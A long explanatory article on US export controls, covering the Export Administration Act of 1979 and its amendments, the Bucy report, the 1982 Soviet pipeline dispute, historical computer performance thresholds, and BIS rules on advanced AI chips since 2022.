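# The Export Administration Act of 1979 and US export controls on advanced computing since 2022

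## How US export controls work and which statute they rest on

The Export Administration Act of 1979 (the 1979 Act) was the basis for the modern US system of licensing exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have civilian uses but can also be used by an army or in a weapons program. Congress repealed nearly all of it in August 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act). The controls on advanced computer chips that began in October 2022 are based on the 2018 Act, not the 1979 Act.

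The confusion is understandable, since the regulations still carry the old law's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls, does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS made the first chip controls by amending the EAR in a rule of October 7, 2022, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. Even in August 2026, the opening section of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, last amended in 2004, attributed the government's legal authority to "the Export Administration Act and other statutes."

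The 1979 Act expired for the last time in 2001. The President then declared a national emergency and invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to keep the regulations in force, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). This arrangement lasted seventeen years. The authority line of *Definitions of Terms* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, cites the lapsed 1979 Act first, then IEEPA, then a 2001 executive order. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It repealed most of the 1979 Act, sections 4601 to 4610 and 4614 to 4623 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, but left sections 4611 to 4613 in place. It also kept the existing regulations by defining the EAR to cover both the text in force under IEEPA on August 13, 2018, and whatever BIS has issued under the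 new statute since.

A rule on chips therefore needs support in the text of the 2018 Act, but much of the rule's vocabulary is older. The parts of the EAR that cover scope, the control list and definitions date back to a March 1996 text. Commerce regulates exports of AI chips because they are dual-use goods. The State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions-related restrictions, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear technology and equipment.

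### Items and exports

The 2018 Act defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. Under the Act, technology includes information, tangible or intangible, that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item. The Act leaves the definitions of commodity and software to the regulations. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply other than software and technology, and software as a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression." It also adds operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing to the activities in the Act's definition of technology.

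Under the EAR, an AI chip is a commodity, the program that runs on it is software, and the process instructions a factory would need to make the chip are technology. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. Services are harder to classify. BIS used to advise that a company providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because it sent the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the BIS rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice.

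BIS has jurisdiction over every item in the United States and every US-origin item, wherever it is. Its jurisdiction also covers foreign-made goods if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of their value for most destinations, or more than 10 percent for the most heavily restricted ones. For some goods, any amount is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, certain foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR because their makers used US technology, software or equipment. Published information and software are not subject to the EAR, nor are the results of fundamental research or what universities teach in catalog courses. An item that is subject to the EAR but appears on no control list is designated EAR99. Being subject to the EAR means only that BIS could require a license, and many EAR99 items need none.

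Under the 2018 Act, "export" covers both shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Exporters call the second kind a deemed export, and BIS treats it as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese engineer in California on a work visa is a foreign person until she gets a green card, because Congress excluded lawful permanent residents from the definition. BIS's definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which a machine executes.

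A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. Looking at the outside of a server would not ordinarily count as a release. Giving someone a password or decryption key needs the same authorization as giving them the technology it protects, if the giver knows that an unauthorized release will follow. Sending or storing unclassified technology and software abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption protects the data to the standard BIS sets and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo.

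US export controls can also apply to reexports and in-country transfers, which happen after the first export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or a release of technology or source code abroad to a national of a third country. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user within the same foreign country. For example, a data center in Kuala Lumpur that sells its servers to a neighboring company is making an in-country transfer and may need a US license.

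### Lists, uses, users and letters

Most license requirements start from the Commerce Control List, which BIS keeps under section 4813 of the 2018 Act. A list-based control depends on what the item is and where it is going, so a buyer may have to wait for a license even if their purpose is innocent.

An end-use control applies when the exporter knows that an item will be used for a restricted purpose. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a recent control requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the center gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. End-user controls apply to named parties. BIS requires a license for sales to foreign companies and organizations on its Entity List, even when the same sale to another buyer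 might not need one.

"Knowledge" is broader here than in everyday speech. It includes awareness of a high probability that a fact exists or will come about, and BIS infers such awareness when an exporter consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS asks exporters to look out for "red flags," meaning suspicious circumstances in the information that reaches them. If there are none, the exporter may rely on what the customer has said and has no duty to check it, unless a particular rule imposes one. A buyer who lies well can therefore defeat a control of this kind without the seller breaking any rule. For the new data-center control, BIS has also asked exporters to obtain records of how the data center checks its own customers, and it treats a refusal to supply enough information as a red flag.

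BIS can also require a license without relying on the list or on what the exporter knows. Under section 4813(a)(15), it may inform persons, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation, that they need a license to export. The individual notice is called an is-informed letter. It binds the company that receives it and takes effect without a public rulemaking, so BIS can act quickly, and competitors and the public may not learn of the letter. Congress set no test in that paragraph for when BIS may send one, but BIS has written tests into particular regulations. Under the data-center rule, for instance, it may notify a party that the items present an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, the restricted end use. On its face, the paragraph concerns licenses "to export," so a letter would still have to apply to an export as the Act defines the term.

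BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups, each labeled with a letter and a number. Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries of concern for national security and missile technology, respectively, and a country can belong to several groups. The lists change with foreign policy. In early 2026, BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 to match a November 2025 change to the State Department's arms-export rules. The removal changed how every EAR control that refers to D:5 applies to Cambodia.

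### Reading an ECCN

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most important one for AI is 3A090, which covers advanced computing chips. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains what the characters in the code mean.

The 3 is the category. The ten categories run from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace). Category 3 is electronics, 4 is computers, and 5 is telecommunications and information security.

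The A is the product group. Every category uses the same five groups: A for equipment and its components, B for machines that make, test or inspect such items, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.

Finished chips fall under 3A, and machines for making chips fall under 3B. In January 2025, BIS created entry 4E091 for AI model weights, which classifies them as computer technology rather than software.

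The range in which the last three digits fall indicates the reason for control: 000 to 099 for national security, 100 to 199 for missile technology, 200 to 299 for nuclear nonproliferation, and so on. The first 0 in 3A090 therefore indicates national security. The 9 after it probably marks a control that the United States imposes alone. BIS gives no rule for the combination 09, but it uses a 9 in the same position for unilateral controls in entries such as 2A290 and 2B991. The final 0 is a serial number.

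The number is only a rough guide to the legal ground, though. BIS's license requirement for 3A090 is in section 742.6 of the EAR, which covers regional stability. Anyone who wants to know why an item needs a license has to read its entry, which has a heading, sections on license requirements and license exceptions, and a list of the items it controls.

Lowercase letters after the number mark the paragraphs of that list. Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b sort chips by computing power, mainly by a measure called total processing performance, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain such chips. BIS added ".z" paragraphs, such as 5A992.z and 4A003.z, to other entries to cover items that belong there but also meet the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. For example, a server with encryption functions may fall under Category 5, where the ordinary controls are much lighter. If it also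 meets those limits, it keeps its usual classification but is subject to the chip controls as well.

### From classification to license

For most items, the next step is to check the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. BIS gives the example of an exporter who wants to send Chad an item worth $10,000, classified under a fictional entry, 2A000.a. The entry refers to one national security column and one anti-terrorism column. Chad has an X only in the national security column, but one X is enough to require a license unless a license exception applies. An exception is a standing permission to ship without a license under stated conditions. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, so the exporter has to check whether the shipment qualifies for another.

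Suppose a company in California wants to sell an AI server that contains chips within 3A090.a. The server is in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR. Because it is a computer containing such chips, it belongs in 4A090.a, or in a .z paragraph if another function puts it in a different entry. For these items, BIS sets out the destinations in section 742.6 instead of relying on the chart, and whether the sale needs a license depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the server is delivered.

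The headquarters test dates from November 2023. It came into doubt after BIS moved it to another section as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and then announced that it would not enforce that rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS settled the point in guidance of May 31, 2026: the requirement still applied, wherever in the world the buyer operated. Five more countries came under the destination rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. For the California company the results look like this:

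| Delivery address | Buyer | License under the list-based rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | German company | No |
| Germany | Subsidiary of a company headquartered in China | Yes, because of the headquarters |
| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysia | Qualifying company with a US-headquartered parent | No, but the exporter must report the transaction |
| China | Any company | Yes |

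The sale may still need a license even if the answer in the table is "no." The German company might rent computing power to a customer headquartered in China on a large enough scale to trigger the data-center control, or it might be on the Entity List, or BIS might have sent the seller a letter about this sale. If no such restriction applies, the seller ships the server and enters "NLR," for "no license required," in the export filing.

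If an export requires a license and no exception applies, the seller applies to BIS, which may not charge a fee. Other departments help review applications, and an interagency committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides by majority vote in the cases that reach it. Congress said that BIS should generally finish within 30 days, but only as a "sense of Congress," so applicants cannot enforce that deadline. Congress did require the licensing procedure to provide for the denial of any export that would have a significant negative impact on the US defense industrial base.

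The company's chance of getting a license depends largely on the review policy, which is the starting assumption BIS publishes for each kind of item and destination. Reviewers need a reason to refuse under a presumption of approval, while the applicant must give them a reason to agree under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review officially favors neither outcome. BIS can change the policy without changing the license requirement, and this may affect trade as much as a new control would. On January 15, 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The California company would still have to apply before sending its server to Shanghai, and whether it had a realistic chance of approval would depend on which chips the server contained.

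BIS can attach conditions to a license and later suspend or revoke it. The server stays subject to the EAR after delivery. If the buyer in Malaysia resells it to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer, and the buyer must go through the same steps before handing it over.

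## The Export Administration Act of 1979

President Carter signed the 1979 Act on September 29, 1979, one day before the law it replaced expired. Since the start of the Cold War, the Export Control Act of 1949 had given the executive branch broad power to keep goods from the Soviet bloc. Congress adopted a more trade-friendly policy with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014) dates to December 30 of that year. That Act dropped "control" from the title and made encouraging trade a declared aim, alongside restricting goods of military value.

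During the détente of the 1970s, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union eased, and American companies and their rivals in Europe and Japan had more opportunities to sell in the East. A US license requirement achieves little if the customer can buy an equivalent machine elsewhere, so Congress amended the 1969 Act in *Public Law 95-52* (1977) to address this "foreign availability." Pentagon officials, meanwhile, worried that trade was giving the Soviet Union technical know-how, which would outlast any machines it bought.

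### The Bucy report

In February 1976, the Defense Science Board gave the Secretary of Defense *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, the report of a task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments. The task force's subcommittees of officials and company executives studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include semiconductors. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the solid-state subcommittee.

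The task force concluded that a country gains far more from learning to design and manufacture a product than from buying one. A computer or jet engine reflects what its makers knew when they developed it, and the members thought that taking one apart rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. Know-how also lets the recipient make its own advances. The task force wrote that once know-how is released, "it can neither be taken back nor controlled."

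The members ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over in working order, ranked highest, followed by licenses with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Product sales without maintenance and operating data ranked near the bottom, as did brochures and trade exhibits. The Defense Science Board called the ranking "obviously arbitrary" because it rested on the members' judgment, but the four subcommittees had largely agreed on it.

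The task force wanted the government to concentrate on three categories of export:

- arrays of design and manufacturing know-how
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing
- products that come with sophisticated know-how for operating, applying or maintaining them

A keystone machine is one that completes a production line. A factory that can buy everything else on the open market still cannot make the product without it.

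The task force based the strictness of a control on the technological gap between the United States and the buyer's country. If both countries were improving the same technology incrementally, the buyer would eventually catch up, and a control could only preserve some lead time. If the United States had made a revolutionary advance, the task force advised denying exports of all the key elements of that advance.

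The task force had little faith in promises about use and preferred to judge a product by what it could do. A buyer's end-use statement could not stop a factory from making military parts with a machine capable of making them. Some sales of large computers had required the seller to keep staff on site and submit monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine. The task force doubted that sellers would report their own customers, and pointed out that even innocent use trained programmers whom the Soviet government could later reassign.

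The task force wanted tighter control of know-how but lighter control of most products. The export office was receiving more than 200 license applications a day, of which only 20 to 25 concerned Communist countries, and was giving routine product sales as much attention as transfers of know-how. The advice also suited the companies on the panel, which had products to sell and manufacturing methods to protect. Congress still adopted much of it. The three categories appear almost word for word in section 5(d)(2) of the 1979 Act, with "products" changed to "goods."

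### Purposes and definitions

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* opened with a finding that Americans' ability to trade abroad was a fundamental concern of policy. Section 3 allowed export controls "only to the extent necessary" for three purposes. The government could restrict goods and technology that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. It could restrict them to significantly further US foreign policy or to meet declared international obligations. It could also restrict goods to protect the domestic economy from shortages and the inflation that foreign demand might cause. Under section 4(d), the government could require permission to export only to carry out the policies in section 3.

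The Act divided exports into goods and technology. It defined technology as information and know-how for designing, producing, using or reconstructing goods, "including computer software and technical data." It therefore treated software as a kind of technology, whereas the 2018 Act lists software separately. The original text did not define "export," but it allowed regulations to cover the financing, transporting or "other servicing of exports," so a service could come under the Act through its connection to an export.

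The Secretary of Commerce kept the list of controlled goods and technology and issued three main types of license. A validated license covered one specific export, and a qualified general license covered several. A general license authorized exports without an application, much as a license exception does now.

### National security and foreign policy controls

Section 5 covered national security controls and section 6 covered foreign policy controls. The President could often justify controlling the same shipment under either section, but his choice determined which tests and duties applied.

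| | Section 5: national security | Section 6: foreign policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Significant contribution to military potential that would harm US security | Necessary to further foreign policy significantly or fulfill declared international obligations |
| Commerce's main partner | Defense Department | State Department |
| Duration | No separate expiry date | One year, renewable for up to a year at a time |
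| Before a new control | Defense and Commerce had to agree on the list, or the President decided | The President had to consider six criteria, try other means and consult industry |
| Reporting | In the annual report to Congress | Immediate notice and a report on each control |
| Comparable foreign supply | No validated license requirement, unless the President found that lifting it would harm security | The President had to seek the other suppliers' cooperation |

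Section 6(b) required the President to consider six criteria: how likely a control was to work, given what other countries could supply; whether it fitted the rest of US policy; how other countries would react; how it would affect American exporters; whether the government could enforce it; and what would happen without it. He did not have to reach any particular conclusion on any of them.

Congress told the President to consult it "in every possible instance" before imposing a foreign policy control. The report that followed had to give his conclusions on each criterion and the results of any alternatives he had tried, or explain why he had tried none. When a control fulfilled a treaty or other international agreement, the President did not have to weigh the criteria, consult industry or try other means first, but he still had to consult and notify Congress.

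Section 5 gave the Defense Department a strong position but required no such case for each control. The department could review proposed exports to countries under national security controls and recommend that the President block them. If he overruled it, he had to send Congress the department's recommendation and a statement of his decision. The President could not base policy toward a country only on the fact that its government was Communist. He also had to consider the country's relations with the United States and whether it would control the resale of American goods.

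### Limits on the executive

The main limit on section 5 was foreign availability. The Secretary had to keep reviewing whether controlled countries could get comparable goods from elsewhere, including from US allies. For example, an American company might apply to sell a machine tool to Hungary while a Swiss company was offering a similar one. If the Swiss supply was large and good enough to make a refusal pointless, the Secretary had to approve an otherwise proper application and then decide whether to drop the validated license requirement altogether.

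This had two weaknesses. The exporter's own statement was not sufficient evidence without other support, and the President could keep the control by finding that its absence would harm national security. The Secretary then had to publish that finding, with a short statement of its basis and an estimate of the economic cost, and the President had to open negotiations with the foreign supplier's government. The original Act set no deadline for those negotiations, so the American exporter could wait indefinitely while its competitor made the sale. Congress earmarked $1.25 million a year for foreign availability assessments in 1980 and 1981, out of $8 million for running the whole Act.

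The Act put Bucy's advice into practice through a list of militarily critical technologies. The Secretary of Defense had to publish a first version by October 1, 1980, built around the three categories and specific enough to guide licensing officers. Congress intended the list to limit national security controls, as far as possible, to what was militarily critical. But by July 1982 the Reagan administration wanted a longer list, the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported.

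Controls could also outlast their purpose as technology improved. The Secretary had to review controls shared with allies at least every three years and all others every year. Under a procedure called indexing, he could annually raise the performance level that triggered a license requirement, which mattered particularly for computers. Anything below the new level came off the list unless another agency objected and he agreed with the objection. Affected industries could ask for a technical advisory committee with company and government members. If the committee certified that a product was available abroad, the Secretary had to investigate.

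Most of the controls depended on cooperation through the Coordinating Committee (COCOM), an informal group of Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland that had agreed since the early 1950s on what to withhold from Communist states. Bucy's task force thought COCOM indispensable but leaky, because some members could not control technical data under their own laws and others interpreted the common list loosely. In section 5(i), Congress directed the President to seek a published list, regular high-level meetings, better enforcement, and a reduction of the controls to a level that every member would accept and could enforce.

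### Shortages and boycotts

Section 7 allowed the President to limit exports of scarce goods, but not of technology. Much of the section concerned particular industries. Congress restricted exports of Alaskan crude oil, phased out exports of unprocessed western red cedar logs from state and federal lands over three years, and banned exporting horses by sea unless the Secretary was satisfied that none was going for slaughter. Farm exports had special protection. If the President restricted them because of a shortage or for foreign policy reasons, Congress had 30 days to cancel the restriction by resolution.

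Section 8 required regulations prohibiting Americans from joining a foreign country's boycott of a country friendly to the United States. A company could not refuse to do business with the boycotted country under an agreement with the boycotting country, or tell the boycotting government about its employees' religion or national origin. The prohibition covered the foreign subsidiaries of American companies if the parent controlled them in fact. Anyone who received a boycott request had to report it to Commerce and say whether they intended to comply.

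### Deadlines, penalties and the courts

Section 10 set a timetable for license applications. If Commerce did not need another department's view, it had 90 days to decide. Otherwise it had 30 days to refer the application. The other department then had 30 days to reply and could take 30 more, after which Commerce had 90 days to decide. A department that missed its deadline counted as having no objection. Review by COCOM could add another 60 days, and the Secretary could extend the deadlines for applications of exceptional importance and complexity.

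An applicant whose license decision was overdue could petition the Secretary and, if the delay was not corrected within 30 days, ask a federal district court to enforce the timetable. The court could order Commerce to decide, but this section gave it no power to grant the license. Applicants have no such right to enforce the 30-day target in the 2018 Act.

A court could punish a knowing violation with a fine of up to $50,000 or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater, and up to five years in prison. If the exporter acted willfully and knew that the goods would benefit a country under national security or foreign policy controls, the $50,000 figure rose to $100,000 and the maximum prison term to ten years. The government could also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

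Section 13 exempted nearly everything done under the Act from the ordinary federal rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Congress said it intended the public to be able to comment on new controls "to the extent practicable," but Commerce could put a rule into force immediately. A company refused a license could appeal to the Secretary but could not challenge the decision in court in the usual way. The one exception was penalties for breaking the boycott rules, which Commerce could impose only after notice and an opportunity for a formal hearing.

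The strongest check on the executive was political. The Act's authority expired on September 30, 1983, so the President had to ask Congress to renew it within four years. A disagreement over renewal could also leave the controls without a statutory basis, as happened more than once.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

Before that date, the Reagan administration tested the scope of section 6. Western European companies had contracted to supply a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their countries. On December 30, 1981, the administration tightened its controls on oil and gas equipment in response to the Soviet role in repressing the Polish trade union Solidarity. According to the law review article *Dresser Industries*, the stated goal was to keep the Soviet Union from getting the equipment and technology it needed to finish the pipeline.

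Officials then disagreed about whether the controls covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries and foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses. The State Department opposed the broader reading. In February 1982, it warned in the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982) that extending the controls would divide the alliance, and it called the legal authority over licensees "murky."

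President Reagan extended them anyway. The new rules took effect on June 22, 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982), and widened the earlier controls in three ways:

- Companies abroad needed US permission to reexport American oil and gas machinery and parts to the Soviet Union.
- Subsidiaries abroad needed permission even for equipment and data that were not American.
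- Foreign companies needed permission to export products derived from US technical data if they had given certain assurances or agreed by contract to follow US export rules, or if an American company received royalties for the data.

The royalty condition applied no matter when the data had left the United States. A French manufacturer that had licensed an American turbine design years earlier and signed a lawful contract with a Soviet buyer could therefore need the US government's permission to deliver.

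French, British, Italian and German companies defied the ban, the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported. One of them was Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Dallas company. The administration responded by cutting these companies off from American oil and gas equipment and technology. Cogswell's *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* describes a major crisis between the United States and its Western European allies.

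The European Community (1982) stated its legal objections on August 12. A state may normally regulate conduct on its own territory and by its nationals elsewhere, but the Community argued that these rules did neither. The International Court of Justice had determined a company's nationality mainly by its place of incorporation and registered office, although the Community acknowledged that the case concerned diplomatic protection. Most of the subsidiaries were European by that test. The Community argued that licensees had even weaker ties to the United States, because goods and technology "do not have any nationality."

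International law lets a state act, within limits, against conduct abroad that threatens its security. But the administration had imposed the controls under section 6, its foreign policy power, instead of section 5, and the Community argued that it could not now defend them on security grounds. The Community also cited section 8, which barred American companies from taking part in another country's boycott, and objected that the June rules required European companies to take part in an American one.

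Under American law, the administration had a stronger case for controlling subsidiaries than licensees. Section 6 covered exports by "any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States," which Congress had left undefined, but elsewhere the Act counted foreign subsidiaries controlled by US companies as US persons. An independent licensee was not a US person, so the rule had to base jurisdiction over its products on the US data used to make them. Today's foreign direct product rule uses the same basis for jurisdiction.

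The European Community also doubted that the controls met the criteria in section 6(b). It said that Soviet industry could complete the line with its own equipment, and that existing pipelines had enough spare capacity for deliveries to begin on time in 1984. It also predicted that the controls would encourage the Soviet Union to build better turbines and persuade Europeans that American suppliers were unreliable. The Community was not neutral, since it wanted the gas and feared for its companies' contracts. Legally, the President only had to consider the criteria, so the Community's forecast did not prevent him from imposing the controls.

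Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on November 13, 1982. They had shown that section 6 did little to restrain a determined president, since its tests did not prevent controls that the allies rejected and foreign companies were prepared to disobey.

### The amendments of 1985 and 1988

Congress took until July 1985 to agree on a response, and the Act lapsed in the meantime. The *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* turned most of the section 6 criteria into conditions. The President could impose, expand or extend a foreign policy control only if he determined that it was likely to achieve its purpose and that negotiation or other means could not. He also had to find that foreign reactions were unlikely to defeat the control, that its benefits were at least equal to the damage to American business, and that the government could enforce it effectively. A looser test applied to renewals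 of controls already in force.

The president now had to report to Congress before imposing a foreign policy control and send a copy to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. He had to consult allies as well as industry. GAO concluded in *Foreign Policy Export Controls* that the changes limited his discretion to use controls to change or punish another country's behavior, because he could not maintain such a control if the goods were widely available abroad.

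Congress also protected existing contracts. According to a White House memo in the Reagan Library, the President could interrupt them only by certifying that "a breach of the peace" posed a direct threat to US strategic interests and that stopping the deliveries would help address it. The December 1981 and June 1982 controls had no such condition. The new limits, according to the memo, applied only to controls under the 1979 Act. A president who declared a national emergency could use IEEPA without making any of these findings.

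Congress also did not narrow the wording that had extended the controls to Europe. Section 6 still covered goods and technology "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and exports by any person subject to that jurisdiction. The 1985 law extended foreign policy controls to transactions they would not otherwise cover if those transactions were arranged to evade a control. The allies gained consultation and some security for existing contracts, but no promise that US law would not apply to their companies.

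The changes tightened some national security controls and loosened others. The government now had to review the full list every year. If the President kept a control despite foreign availability, he had six months, extendable by 12, to negotiate an end to the foreign supply. If he failed, the validated license requirement had to end. The government now had to accept an exporter's written claim about foreign supply if reasonable evidence supported it and no reliable evidence contradicted it, and a new Office of Foreign Availability gathered the information. Congress also adopted the other half of Bucy's proposal, requiring "suitable reductions" in controls on products whenever the government established adequate controls on the technology and keystone equipment behind them.

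A new provision barred Commerce from imposing a national security control on a product solely because it contained a microprocessor that nobody could use or alter for another function. To control a washing machine containing such a chip under section 5, for example, the government had to show that the machine's own functions had military value.

Congress was tougher on diversion, dropping the aim of reducing COCOM's controls and telling the President to seek uniform penalties, more inspections and fewer exceptions to the common list. In return, it removed the section 5 license requirement for exports to COCOM countries if the goods were at a level where COCOM required only notification for sales to Communist countries. Other governments could get similar treatment by adopting comparable controls. Reagan (1985) called the result "an acceptable balance" when he signed the law.

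In January 1987, the Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported on a draft study by a panel under Lew Allen Jr., a former Air Force chief of staff. The study found that strict controls could improve security only in the "shrinking number of cases" where the United States alone had the technology. Several veteran defense officials were among those who questioned the Pentagon's estimates that controls had saved billions of dollars. If the panel was right, the government's main task was to persuade other suppliers to follow the same rules.

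Congress revised the Act again in the trade law of August 1988. Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015) lists eleven provisions of that law as amendments to section 5. The law eased trade with cooperating countries, and companies generally no longer needed a national security license to reexport US parts inside a foreign product if the parts made up 25 percent or less of its value. Congress also responded to a breach of COCOM controls by Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which had supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. It added section 11A, which allowed sanctions on foreign companies for such violations, including a ban on selling their products in the United States.

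## Computer performance limits before 2018

The US government limited computer exports by performance before Congress passed the 1979 Act. In March 1974, President Nixon's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) raised the ceiling for sales to Communist countries under simplified procedures from 8 million to 32 million bits per second. Officials reviewed sales of more powerful machines one by one and were to approve them only for peaceful uses.

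The ceiling determined how closely governments reviewed a sale. Papers in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) describe the procedure for computers below it. COCOM approved the export automatically after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer, the buyer signed a promise of peaceful use, and the seller agreed to visit the computer regularly and report on its use. The White House could also make exceptions. In October 1976, it approved a Control Data Corporation computer for China on terms that fell short of the usual safeguards, because the Secretary of State had concluded that the sale served US foreign policy.

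### Processing data rate

Nixon measured computer performance by the processing data rate, roughly the number of bits a processor handled per second. To calculate it, the exporter divided a weighted count of the bits in an arithmetic instruction and in the number it worked on by the time the instruction took. Ignoring the weights, a machine that handled 64 bits in two millionths of a second had a rate of 32 million bits per second, the 1974 ceiling.

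The processing data rate worked less well once computers had several processors. Lawrence, of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed why in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (1989). For processors that shared a memory, the exporter added the full rate of the fastest to three quarters of the rate of each of the others, but processors with their own memories were rated separately, as if they were unconnected.

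Lawrence compared two machines under the limits for China in the 1987 regulations, which BIS's predecessor had revised by the time she wrote. The limits allowed a rate of up to 155 million bits per second with up to 72 million bits of memory, or up to 100 million bits per second with up to 134.5 million bits. Each of her processors had a rate of 88 million bits per second.

- Sixteen processors with separate memories counted as 88 million, so the rules allowed a license.
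- Two processors sharing 80 million bits of memory counted as 88 + (0.75 × 88) = 154 million. That was too fast for one pair of limits, and the memory was too large for the other, so the rules ruled out a license.

China could therefore buy the far more capable machine but not the weaker one. The formula also used the shortest numbers above a set minimum length that a machine could process, although many scientific calculations need longer ones.

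Governments kept raising the limits. In July 1984, COCOM set the ceiling for the Soviet bloc at 48 million bits per second and tightened its controls on designs for making computers, according to the newspaper article *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. Tech Monitor later reported increases to 78 million for the Eastern bloc and 550 million for China.

### MTOPS

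In 1991, the Commerce Department began measuring computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The new formula counted the operations a computer could perform at its theoretical peak, with an operation on 32-bit numbers counting for two thirds of one on 64-bit numbers. A chip that could process 32-bit numbers twice as fast as 64-bit numbers therefore scored a third higher by using them, even if it was no better at the 64-bit arithmetic that weapons designers needed.

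The score depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Government, industry and academic experts who met in December 1997 found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its score by a factor of two, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

In 1992, the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. It raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2006). An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing them to advances in technology.

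### Country tiers and the duty to notify

In January 1996, the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with a system of four country groups, called tiers. It assigned each country to a tier based on the country's record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States, and the risk that buyers there would divert computers.

| Tier | Examples | License required in January 1996 |
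|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and uses; above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Exports essentially prohibited |

The administration drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that it had commissioned from Stanford. Under the study's method, a threshold had to be above the level of machines that no government could keep from spreading, but below the level that important military work required. If the first level rose above the second, no threshold would serve its purpose.

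There was disagreement about whether controls on tier 3 countries had become futile. In September 1998, GAO concluded that these countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. According to *Export Controls*, GAO testimony summarizing the findings, US manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in these countries.

The tier 3 rules also depended on exporters knowing whether a buyer was civilian or military. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha without a license. The institute returned it that November.

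That month, in section 1211 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Defense, State or Energy Department objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. The government could therefore stop a sale to a civilian buyer even when the computer was below the 7,000 MTOPS limit. The law also required the government to inspect these computers after delivery, but by January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700.

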